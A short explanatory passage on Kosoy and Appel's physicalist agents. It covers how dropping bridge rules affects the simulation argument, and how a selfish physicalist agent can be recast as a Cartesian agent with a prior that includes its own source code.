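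Physicalism has a similar effect on the simulation argument. According to Kosoy and Appel, without bridge rules a simulation no longer gains an overwhelming advantage from having data that are easy to locate. They expect their agents to learn faster than Cartesian ones but haven't proved it. The experiments in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tested the underlying approach to uncertainty, not physicalist agents.

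Kosoy and Appel also point out that one can redescribe a selfish physicalist agent as a Cartesian agent with an unusual prior, whose definition includes the agent's own source code, so choosing physicalism is partly a choice of prior. In Sterkenburg's terms, this prior expresses the inductive assumption that the agent is a running program like any other. A highly intelligent Cartesian agent would give that assumption little initial weight and, by Kosoy and Appel's estimate, would need a great deal of data to learn it.
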